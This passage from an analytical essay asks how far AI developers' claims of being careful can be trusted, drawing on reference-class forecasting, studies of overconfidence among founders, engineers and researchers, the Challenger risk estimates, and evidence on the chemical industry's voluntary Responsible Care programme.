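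The base rate should exclude companies until their pledges have been tested. If twenty companies signed a pledge, eight have since had a strong incentive to break it, and four of those eight kept it, the success rate among tested companies is 50%. Counting the twelve untested companies as having kept the pledge would raise the rate to 80%, even though they have not yet faced such an incentive.

Missing cases can also skew the base rate. If Kahneman's curriculum expert had recalled only finished curricula, he would have reported seven to ten years and left out the 40% of teams that gave up. A list of mission-driven companies still in business would likewise omit failures, and a list drawn from newspaper scandals would omit successes. Cantarelli and colleagues repeat the advice to assemble a large pool first and then select from it by stated criteria, which makes it harder to leave out inconvenient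 cases.

### What a handful of cases can tell us

McKinsey's *Beating the odds in market entry* advises companies to build a class of at least five similar past decisions, and preferably more. The class of developers founded on safety grounds is about that size at best. A simple rule shows how little so few cases can establish. If *k* of *n* past cases were successes, the estimated chance of success for the next one is

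(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives the right answer if the forecaster thought every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before looking at any cases, and regards the new case as one more draw from the same class. In effect, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which stops a forecaster from concluding after four failures that success is impossible.

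| Successes in the class | Plain rate | Estimate by the rule | Range with a 90% chance of holding the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 17% | 1% to 45% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 33% | 8% to 66% |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 21% | 13% to 31% |
| 11 of 50 | 22% | 23% | 14% to 33% |

With four cases, recoding one company from failure to success doubles the estimate, from 17% to 33%. A dispute over what OpenAI promised in 2015 could be enough to cause that change. With fifty cases, the same recoding moves the estimate from 21% to 23%, which would change hardly any decisions. Four cases also don't narrow the range of plausible success rates much. Even if all four are failures, a true success rate of 40% is still quite possible.

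With only four real cases, the two imaginary ones make up a third of the data, so the 17% depends a good deal on the initial assumption that every rate was equally likely. A broader class can supply a better assumption. In *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, Thorn (2017) defends preferring the more specific class and argues that when its rate is uncertain, one can often estimate it from the frequency in the broader class.

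A forecaster can start with the success rate of the broad class and adjust it using cases from the narrow one. Suppose the broad class has a success rate of 20%, and the forecaster gives this as much weight as ten narrow cases, or two successes and eight failures. If all four real cases in the narrow class failed, the estimate becomes 2/14, or 14%. If one of the four succeeded, it becomes 3/14, or 21%. The disputed case still counts, but it no longer doubles the estimate. The weight of ten cases depends on how alike the forecaster judges the two classes to be, and somebody who thinks they are very different should use a smaller number. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a simulation study in which combining a reference class with a model of the particular project, by a similar kind of updating, gave smaller errors than either did alone.

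### Several classes, one range

No single class in the table is good enough to rely on alone, so an evaluator should work out a rate for each and look at the spread. Suppose the four rates are 17%, 21%, 33% and 40%. A regulator who would accept a company's own safety tests only if the company were at least 90% likely to keep its promises doesn't have to decide which class is best, because all four rates are far below 90%. A job applicant who would join a company that was at least 30% likely to keep its promises does have to decide, because two of the rates are below her threshold and two are above it. She can look for evidence of whether the developer is more like the companies in the two lower classes or the two higher ones.

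Averaging the four rates would give her 28% and hide the problem. It would also count some companies more than once. OpenAI belongs to three of the four classes because it signed the 2024 pledge, began as an alternative to profit-driven AI, and took large outside investments, so one decision about how to code it can shift three of the rates. Because of this overlap, agreement among the rates is weaker evidence than it would be if the classes shared no companies.

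A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, but evaluators can also use it to avoid reaching a conclusion. If they keep adding reference classes, the range will eventually run from nearly 0 to nearly 100% and rule out almost nothing. They should include a class only if someone can explain, before counting outcomes, why its members faced the pressure that the developer will face.

### The case against the outside view

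Some of the sharpest objections come from people who like reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists what people discussing AI had come to call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, and adjusting an estimate by an intuitive amount to correct for bias. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses of the term involve a reference class.

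Kokotajlo thinks calling loose reasoning "the outside view" does harm by giving it the credibility of a tested method. Experiments and forecasting tournaments support using the statistics of similar cases, but not everything else that people call the outside view. Kokotajlo says the phrase has become "an applause light and a smokescreen for over-reliance on intuition", and recommends dropping it and saying what one is actually doing. Someone who says "Every idealistic tech company sells out in the end" may be making a reference class forecast, drawing an analogy with two or three famous firms, or only expressing a mood, and a listener should be able to find out which.

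Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for many years, replied that he doubted new words would help. He expected people to say "reference class" while still picking whichever class gave the answer they wanted, and to accuse anyone who objected of taking the inside view. He proposed treating the argument as an analogy, with only an analogy's weight, if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. He said the experiments in which the outside view did well involved another case of the same kind, such as predicting how late someone will be with this year's Christmas presents from how late they were in earlier years. That is different from choosing five historical events that all ended the same way and declaring that a sixth belongs with them.

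The objection is stronger for novel events. Engineers had no record of earlier crewed Moon landings to consult, but they understood rockets and orbits in detail, and their first attempt succeeded. If a developer understood its models that well, the failure rate of ambitious start-ups would be a poor reason to doubt it. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that many prediction problems are "essentially unique", and that in those cases the expert has only the details of the case to go on. They also warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure they proposed.

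### What survives the objections

Yudkowsky's test counts against some of the candidate classes. An AI developer differs from a chemical company in more ways than one chemical company differs from another, so the chemical industry's accident record is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. The class of pledge signatories passes the test easily, since the developer being judged is usually one of them.

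But how different two cases are depends on what is being predicted. Kahneman and Tversky observed that the costs of developing two unrelated technologies are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects exceeded their budgets are much easier to compare, because those depend on how realistic the planners were, and planners everywhere have similar faults. Similarly, whether chemicals caused disasters is a poor basis for predicting whether AI will, but whether chemical companies kept voluntary promises once they became expensive may help predict whether AI companies will, because that depends on managers, money and competitors. Chemical firms can therefore inform the durability claim even though they are a poor guide to sufficiency.

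Other readers of Kokotajlo's essay thought it went too far. One reviewer on LessWrong argued that many of the listed uses are legitimate, and that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", yet nobody proposes giving those up. The reviewer suggested that speakers consider which meaning they intend and that listeners ask. Kokotajlo called this more moderate version very sensible but stood by the stronger one. A commenter on another forum suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". That change fits the evidence better than either dropping the term or using it as before, because comparing the four classes shows that there is more than one outside view.

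Another commenter questioned Yudkowsky's picture of the bag. Treating this Christmas as another draw from the same bag as the last ten is also a judgement (should it be the last ten, or every Christmas since childhood?), though a much easier one. On this view, a proper reference class differs from a loose analogy only in degree, and people can bend any method towards the answer they want. That seems right, but an evaluator who rejects every class because none fits perfectly has to fall back on the developer's own account of itself, which is even easier to bend.

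Kahneman and Tversky also answer the objection that base rates miss exceptional cases, which is what developers claim to be when they call themselves the careful exception. They grant that forecasts pulled towards the class average will hardly ever predict an outcome beyond anything seen before. But a forecaster with imperfect judgement can catch a few true exceptions only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional. Suppose 10 of 100 developers are real exceptions, and an evaluator recognises 8 of them but also mistakes 30 of the other 90 for exceptions. Of the 38 developers labelled exceptional, 30 are ordinary. Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. A venture investor may accept thirty failures to get eight successes, but a regulator who exempts thirty ordinary developers from outside checks has made a serious mistake.

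These replies don't extend the method to events without precedent. Flyvbjerg admits that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes beyond all past experience, and the catastrophes that most worry AI developers are of that kind. A regulator can use the record of past promises to estimate roughly how likely a company is to keep running its safety tests when they delay a launch, but finding out whether those tests would catch a danger nobody has seen yet requires studying the models themselves.

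## How well do founders, engineers and researchers judge themselves?

A developer's sincere belief that it is careful is good evidence only if careless developers seldom believe the same of themselves. Psychologists and economists have measured for decades how well people's opinions of themselves match the facts. They have mostly studied students, business owners, engineers and academics, and mostly asked about skill or success, so their results may not apply to safety at an AI company.

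### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. For example, a student might believe she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high compared with others, like a student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the range contains it less than half the time.

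A developer can make all three mistakes about its own care. It commits overplacement if it exaggerates how careful it is compared with other developers, and overestimation if it exaggerates how adequate its precautions are. It commits overprecision if, for example, it puts its chance of a serious accident at 0.1% to 0.2% when its tests couldn't distinguish 0.1% from 5%.

Someone prone to one of these errors is not necessarily prone to the others. Moore and Healy tested this with 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University, each of whom took 18 ten-question quizzes of easy, medium and hard difficulty. The students earned money for ranking high and for predicting scores accurately, so they had a reason to give honest guesses. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, they estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. In the table, overplacement is the lead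 they thought they had over that person minus their actual lead.

| Quiz | Average score | Average guess at own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, students guessed more than double their real score and still thought they had done worse than other people. On easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their score and overestimated their rank. They got full feedback after every round, but after 18 rounds they were no better at estimating their scores.

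People can misjudge how they compare with others without being vain, because they know a little about their own performance and less about anyone else's, and fill the gap with what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz and gets 9. Perhaps the quiz was easy, or she did unusually well. If she gives the two explanations equal weight, she will guess that other people averaged 7. But if the quiz was easy and everyone else also expected 5 and got 9, they will all make the same guess and think they beat the average by two points. On a quiz where everyone gets 1, they will all guess that the others got 3 and think they did worse than average.

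Some parts of being careful with AI are easy, such as publishing a safety policy, and a company that has published one may forget how many of its rivals have too. Making sure that a system more capable than its makers never does anything catastrophic may be very hard. For a task like that, the quiz results suggest that a company could rate itself modestly against its rivals and still be far too hopeful about its safeguards, so its modesty is no reason to trust its claim that those safeguards are sufficient.

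### Founders and their odds

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, studied 2,994 members of an American small-business federation who had recently become owners. About 64% had started their business and 30% had bought it. The typical owner had run the business for a year and worked 60 hours a week or more. Each owner rated the chances of success, from 0 to 10 out of 10, for their own business and for "any business like yours".

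| | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Gave 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Gave 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Only 5% of the owners thought their own chances were worse than those of similar businesses, while 68% thought they were better. In the earlier research that Cooper and colleagues collected, between 50% and 71% of businesses had closed or changed hands within five years. That isn't quite the same as failing, since some owners sell at a profit, and the survey didn't define success. Still, the owners were more realistic about similar businesses than about their own. An AI developer does something similar when it warns that the industry is reckless and then describes itself as the exception.

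Poorly prepared owners were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones. Cooper and colleagues recorded nine things that earlier studies had linked to success, such as education, experience, partners and starting capital, and together these explained about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves. People who had just started were as optimistic as those who had been trading for 16 months or more. This makes the optimism hard to correct for. If every owner had simply added two points, a bank could have subtracted two points and still learned which businesses were most likely to succeed.

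The researchers suspect this is partly because people tend to talk up a choice once they have made it. Nearly every statement an AI founder makes about the company's care also comes after the choice to start it.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo looked for a cause in a 1999 experiment. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) describes its design and reports an attempt to repeat it. Each player starts a round with $10 and hears how many entrants the market has room for. A player who stays out keeps the $10. If there is room for four, the four highest-ranked entrants share $50, and every other entrant loses $10. The entrants as a group therefore lose money if the market has room for all but six or more of them. The experimenters rank players at random in half of the rounds and by their performance at puzzles or trivia in the other half.

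Camerer and Lovallo found that more players entered when rank depended on skill. The effect was largest in sessions where the invitation said skill would affect earnings. People who think they are good at trivia are more likely to answer such an invitation, and the players seem to have forgotten that the other volunteers had answered it for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. The players' forecasts of how many others would enter showed that they didn't enter just because they expected few competitors.

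A worried researcher who leaves one AI company to found a more careful one could make the same mistake. The new company might look exceptionally careful compared with the technology industry as a whole, but its closest rivals may have hired from the same small group of worried researchers.

The experimental support for reference group neglect is weaker than it once looked. Six of the original eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka ran the game in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that betting on skill increased entry. Volunteers who knew that skill would count entered less often, mainly because the women among them did worse than the men on a quiz about sports and current events and sensibly stayed out. In a second experiment, which used addition problems, neither skill nor self-selection affected entry. Evaluators can reasonably ask a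 founder about reference group neglect, but they shouldn't assume it.

Other market experiments fit the quiz results better. In *Overconfidence*, Collins describes work in which people overestimated how they compared with others in markets that looked easy. They underestimated it in markets that looked hard, and too few of them entered those markets.

Confidence may also help founders recover when a business fails. In *Beyond hubris*, Hayward, Forster and colleagues (2010) argue that the good feelings that come with confidence help founders think flexibly and keep the support of colleagues and investors. They base this argument on earlier research and don't test it. Even if they are right, it applies to ventures that people can try again. The owner of a failed café can open another one, and she and her lenders bear most of the losses. A developer's overconfidence about a catastrophic risk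 harms people who had no say in the matter, and there may be no chance to try again.

### Engineers and their managers

In a 1992 study, Todd Zenger asked engineers at two software companies in the San Francisco Bay Area how good they were. According to a researcher in SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, 32% of the engineers at one company and 42% at the other put themselves in their company's top 5%. At least 27 of every 32 engineers who made that claim at the first company were wrong, as were at least 37 of every 42 at the second.

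The same researcher says that supervisors' and colleagues' opinions of a person's work correlate closely with its quality, while the person's own opinion hardly does. But a supervisor can rank people well and still rate them all too highly. *Lake Wobegon on the Job* cites a company whose managers rated 95% of 2,841 employees "Good" or "Superior" and none unacceptable. An AI company's internal reviewers could likewise be right about which team is the most careful and still pass every team too easily.

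NASA's managers and engineers disagreed widely about how risky the space shuttle was. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the high figures and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that if management was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

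Engineers also disagreed with one another. Those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the chance of a failure of the main engines alone at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at Rocketdyne, who were judging their own company's engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, which was the closest of the three to management's figure of 1 in 100,000.

One official, the range safety officer who dealt with the danger from rockets that went wrong, had taken the outside view and counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. Since the shuttle did, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very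 close to 1.0". Feynman wasn't sure whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be, but either way they had treated the need to be careful as evidence that they were careful enough.

Feynman also describes how past success lowered the standard. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. One ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. The designers hadn't meant the rings to erode at all, so Feynman saw the erosion as a warning. A cracked turbine blade in the main engines had originally counted as a failure. Later only a completely broken one did, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

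Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger. That run had a 79% chance if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and was almost certain if the risk was 1 in 100,000, management's figure. The 24 flights therefore favoured management's figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. The loss on the 25th flight favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. When NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

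Feynman didn't settle whether the managers believed their own estimate, writing that they exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "for whatever purpose, be it for internal or external consumption". One disaster also can't prove that managers are usually more optimistic than engineers, because commissions don't investigate the programmes where the managers were right. But claims that a company is careful usually come from its leaders, and NASA's managers were much further from the truth than most of the people who worked on the hardware.

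### Researchers on their own ethics

In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) examine how researchers judge their own ethics, which has more to do with conscience than quizzes or engines do. In 2022 they invited all 33,290 researchers and doctoral students at Sweden's state-funded universities to answer a survey about good research practice, and 11,050 did. Respondents first read eight rules, such as telling the truth about one's research and being open about methods and commercial interests. They then rated how well they followed such rules compared with other researchers in their field, on a seven-point scale with "as much as other researchers" in the middle.

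About 44% of respondents said they followed good practice more than their colleagues did, 55% said about as much, and less than 1% said less. The average rating was 0.65 points above the middle of the scale, and it was above the middle in all 38 subfields with enough respondents to compare. The tendency was strongest in medicine.

Lindkvist and colleagues infer that researchers overrate their own ethics, since a majority can't be better than the median, but only 44% of respondents rated themselves better. The better evidence is that almost nobody said they were worse. Some of this could be due to who answered. If the respondents were right about themselves, the two-thirds who didn't reply would have to be about 0.32 points worse than average to balance them, which isn't far-fetched if careless people also ignore surveys about ethics.

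A second question is harder to explain that way. When respondents compared their field with others, 29% said that researchers in their own field followed good practice more, 8% said less, and 63% saw no difference. Natural scientists, medical researchers, social scientists and humanities scholars all rated their own field higher on average, and they can't all be right. This is the closest match in this literature to a comparative claim by an AI company's staff, because respondents were judging a group they belonged to against groups they knew less well. However, the bias was only about half as large as respondents' bias in favour of themselves.

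People's general tendency to rate themselves above average is well established. Lindkvist and colleagues cite successful replications of a classic study of how drivers rate their own driving, and of the finding that people place themselves above others on easy tasks and below them on hard ones. They add that the tendency looks larger when researchers ask about good qualities, and when people compare themselves with others on a single scale. Their own survey did both, so its numbers may be somewhat high.

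Asking specific questions doesn't stop people from overrating themselves. *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor*, a survey of scientists who experiment on live animals, compared their accounts of their latest paper with reviews of the published literature. Among the scientists, 44% said they had reported assigning animals to groups at random, against 27% in the literature. For calculating sample size in advance, the figures were 18% and 0.5%. The comparison used different papers, and unusually careful scientists may have been more likely to take part. If the gap is real, though, the scientists were overstating something anyone could check by reading their papers.

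### Thinking one's own case is unlike any other

Uniqueness bias is the tendency of planners and managers to see their own case as more unusual than it is. A manager who thinks a project is one of a kind has no reason to look up how similar projects turned out, and so never starts reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (*Uniqueness Bias*, 2024) tested whether this belief is associated with worse results.

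Researchers approached 365 organisations, and 34 of them shared written records of the planned and actual costs of their IT projects. The researchers then interviewed the leaders of 219 completed projects, ranging from $77,000 to $4.5 billion. Each leader rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

For the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point on the scale was associated with about 4.9 percentage points more cost overrun (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.7). On the fitted line, a project that its leader rated 1 would come in about 6% under budget, and one rated 10 about 38% over. Overruns of 76% or more were also much more common among projects with high ratings. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the risk at 1% for a project rated 1 and 37% for one rated 10, although their published coefficients give about 30% for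 a rating of 10.

The rating was not significantly linked to delay in the 108 projects with schedule data, or to benefits in the 38 with benefits data. The researchers attribute this to the small samples, which is a good explanation for the 38 projects but a weaker one for the 108.

They also checked whether the managers were right. For all 59 projects rated 7 or more, they found similar projects, earlier or simultaneous, in the same organisation or industry. Five of the 59 were banks' attempts to comply with new rules, which every other bank in the country was also doing. In another case, a manager at a logistics company rated a project as absolutely unique, although it involved installing a standard warehouse software package that the company already ran in nearly 1,000 other places. The manager explained that nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before.

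The study's weak point is that leaders rated how unusual their projects were after finishing them, when they already knew the final cost. A leader who has spent twice the planned amount has a motive to remember the project as unique, and perhaps a good reason too, if it ran into new problems. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that their statistics can't rule this out. They still think the belief mostly causes the overrun, partly because ratings were also higher for projects with complicated processing and shifting requirements, which suggests that managers weren't just reacting to the final cost. But those features could make a project both feel unusual and cost more. Neither explanation fits the schedule result well, since managers who don't learn from others should also finish late, and managers looking for excuses should want one for lateness too. A better study would collect the ratings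 on each project's first day, before managers know whether it will run over budget.

The study is good evidence that managers call ordinary projects unique, but only suggestive evidence that doing so costs them money. Even the first finding depends on how strictly one defines "unique". Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that hundreds of managers on their courses have failed to name one truly unique project, and by that standard an AI developer can't be unique either. Evaluators need to know whether a project's differences from earlier ones affect the outcome. Apollo's leaders objected when people treated the Moon landings as exceptional, because they thought it put the programme at risk. They preferred to stress how much they could learn from hundreds of earlier spaceflights. Less than twenty years later, NASA officials were explaining why the record of earlier rockets didn't apply to the shuttle.

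Flyvbjerg fell for the bias too when a Swedish official asked him to help estimate the cost of shutting down the country's nuclear power stations. He declined because almost nobody had done it before. The official suggested using Flyvbjerg's figures on roads and railways as a minimum, since a novel job lasting decades could hardly be less risky than building a railway. Sweden adopted the idea. The same reasoning applies to the claim that advanced AI has no precedent. If familiar technologies have gone wrong at a certain rate in the hands of confident people, novelty is a poor reason to expect a lower rate.

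### How most people can reasonably think they are above average

In *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), the economists Benoît and Dubra object to the usual reading of better-than-average surveys. As Lindkvist and colleagues summarise the argument, people who draw the right conclusions from their evidence can still give answers that look overconfident.

Most AI developers could conclude that they are probably in the more careful half without reasoning badly. In an example with invented numbers, 50 of 100 developers are careful and never have a serious incident. The other 50 are careless, and each has a 40% chance of an incident in any year. None of them knows which kind it is. After a year, 20 careless developers have had an incident and know they are careless. The other 80 have clean records, and 50 of those are careful, so each of the 80 should think it has a 62.5% chance of being in the careful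 half.

Counting how many people rate themselves above average therefore proves little. It is more useful to know how sure they are, but these surveys rarely measure that. In the example, the beliefs of all 100 developers average 50%, which matches the share who are careful. If the 80 with clean records each claimed to be 90% sure, the average across all 100 would be 72%, and at least some of the 80 would have to be overconfident.

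Cooper and colleagues did ask for odds, and the owners' answers fail this test. On average, the owners put their own chances at 8.1 in 10 and those of businesses like theirs at 5.9. The two averages should be about equal unless the people in the survey really were better than their peers. They may have been a little better, because owners whose firms closed within months weren't in the survey, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

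Only a limited number of people can reasonably claim a place near the top. If a share *s* of a group each believe with probability *p* that they belong to the top fraction *f*, and nobody is biased, then *s* × *p* can't be more than *f*. Nearly everyone can therefore think they are more likely than not to be in the top half, but at most 10% can think the same about the top 5%. Zenger's engineers were well over this limit, and so were other groups. *Lake Wobegon on the Job* mentions clerical and technical workers, most of whom put themselves in the top tenth of their peers, and Scientific American's *Picture Imperfect* describes a survey in which nearly a million American high school seniors rated their ability to get along with others.

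| Group | Claim | Share who made it | Most who could be right | Most who could reasonably think it likelier than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, first company | Top 5% | 32% | 5% | 10% |
| Engineers, second company | Top 5% | 42% | 5% | 10% |
| Clerical and technical workers | Top 10% | 58% | 10% | 20% |
| High school seniors | Top 1% | 25% | 1% | 2% |

These figures could also have an innocent explanation, which is that people judge themselves by different standards. An engineer who writes fast code may think speed makes a good engineer, while a colleague thinks tidiness does, and both could be near the top by their own standards. Similarly, one AI developer can point to its testing, another to how much it publishes and another to its security, and each may really lead in the area it has chosen. An evaluator can prevent this by specifying the standard before asking developers how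 careful they are.

Founders can also argue, more simply, that they know things outsiders don't. The owner of a new restaurant may already have a contract to supply the hospital next door. An AI company has seen unpublished test results, and knows which launches it delayed and why. That is a good reason to listen when a founder offers a particular fact, but it doesn't justify confidence across a whole group, because private information should make some founders more hopeful than average and others less. Yet only 5% of the owners in Cooper's study thought their chances were worse than their peers'. At NASA, the people with the most private information about the hardware were mostly more worried than the others.

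### From skill to safety

Nobody in these studies was estimating the risk from an advanced AI system. AI developers probably err in the same direction, since shopkeepers, engineers and ethicists' university colleagues all do. But the size of the error varies so much from task to task that no figure in the tables can serve as a standard correction.

The error could be worse for AI developers, partly because feedback may come too late. A student learns her quiz score within minutes, and a shopkeeper knows within a few years whether the shop will last. A developer that wrongly believes it has made a catastrophe very unlikely may see only good results until the catastrophe happens, as NASA did for 24 flights. Involving many people doesn't reliably help either. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite research in which groups were more optimistic than individuals about when they would finish a task, apparently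 because groups concentrate on planning for success.

If making AI safe is as hard as many developers say, the quiz experiment suggests that they will overestimate how well they are doing but won't rank themselves too high against other developers, and may even rank themselves too low. An evaluator who believes that safety is hard should therefore heavily discount developers' claims that their safety work is good enough, and discount their claims to be more careful than others less. One who thinks safety mostly takes routine diligence should be more suspicious of the comparative claims.

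Evaluators can overrate themselves too. An auditor may be sure she is better than most at telling a careful company from one that only sounds careful, but the average auditor probably believes the same of herself.

None of this justifies treating a claim of care as a sign of carelessness. If every engineer in Zenger's data who belonged in the top 5% said so, 5 of every 32 who made the claim at the first company would be right. Hearing the claim should then raise a listener's estimate that the engineer belongs there from 5% to 16%, or to 12% at the second company. The estimate should fall below 5% only if the best engineers made the claim less often than the others did. Moore and Healy cite studies in which especially skilled people underestimated themselves, but that narrows the gap between how the best and the worst see themselves, and boasting would be a bad sign only if the order were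 reversed.

Of the studies here, only the uniqueness study hints at such a reversal, since the managers who made the strongest claims had the worst overruns. But those managers were claiming to be different rather than careful, and they were asked after the money was spent. Cooper and colleagues asked owners before the outcome was known, and found that well-prepared and poorly prepared owners were about equally confident. Where that pattern holds, a founder's confidence shouldn't change a listener's estimate.

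## What have voluntary safety promises been worth in other industries?

A company's opinion of its own care is weak evidence, so evaluators also need to know how public safety promises tend to turn out. AI developers have been making such promises for only a few years, but chemical companies and nuclear utilities have made them since the 1980s, long enough for researchers to measure what followed.

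The chemical industry's voluntary safety promises are the best studied. In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. The public blamed the industry as well as the company, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

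Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes prescribed procedures but not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could have complied by saving paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

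### Did members pollute less?

American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, 130 of which were members in 1990.

They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, based on the size of spill that companies must report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores.

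Members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left partway through. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up. The whole industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half over the period, so many firms could truthfully have advertised a large reduction whether or not they had joined the programme.

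Comparing members with non-members can make a useful programme look ineffective if firms join because they are struggling to cut pollution and want help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. That pressure shouldn't otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme. This reasoning fails if Dow copies cleaner methods from one plant to the other, so the researchers used statistical tests to look for signs of that.

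The published study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. The working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, had found no average effect in most of its calculations and increases of 7% to 9% in a few. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme achieved its aim of getting members to cut pollution more than comparable firms did.

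The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the programme, though estimates of the effect differ widely. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same.

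The same promise may have worked for accidents and failed for pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and everybody hears about it, while the neighbours may never notice a slow release of chemicals. If so, evaluators should trust a developer's promises more when they cover failures that would hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of its models, than when they cover harm that falls on strangers and is hard to trace.

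### Who signs up

King and Lenox also found that large, well-known firms were more likely to be members, and so were firms that polluted more than similar firms. Economists call the second pattern adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mostly the people or companies that other participants least want.

Suppose, using invented figures, that joining a programme costs $2 million in fees and paperwork. A clean firm gains only $1 million in goodwill from membership, because few people were complaining about it. A dirty firm under pressure from campaigners and inspectors gains $3 million, so only dirty firms join. If the programme starts expelling members that don't clean up, and cleaning up costs a dirty firm another $4 million, those firms will leave. Membership then becomes a sign that a firm is clean, and clean firms will join once membership is worth more than $2 million to them.

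Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses moral hazard, where members may stop trying once they have joined, and the related problem of free riding, where every firm has a reason to let others maintain the industry's good name. King and Lenox add that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

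If dirty firms are more likely to be members, membership should slightly lower an evaluator's opinion of a firm. But members may simply have reported their releases more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. Most of the 1990 members also probably didn't choose to join Responsible Care, since they already belonged to the association when it adopted the programme. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join afterwards, so the programme may have had dirty members because it never made them leave.

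Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one firm's accident did to other chemical firms grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the programme existed. Members had earned some of this trust if they were having fewer accidents, but it is hard to see how they had earned it on pollution.

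### Did outside certification help?

The industry changed the programme after these criticisms. An industry representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, every member had to hire independent auditors to certify its management system.

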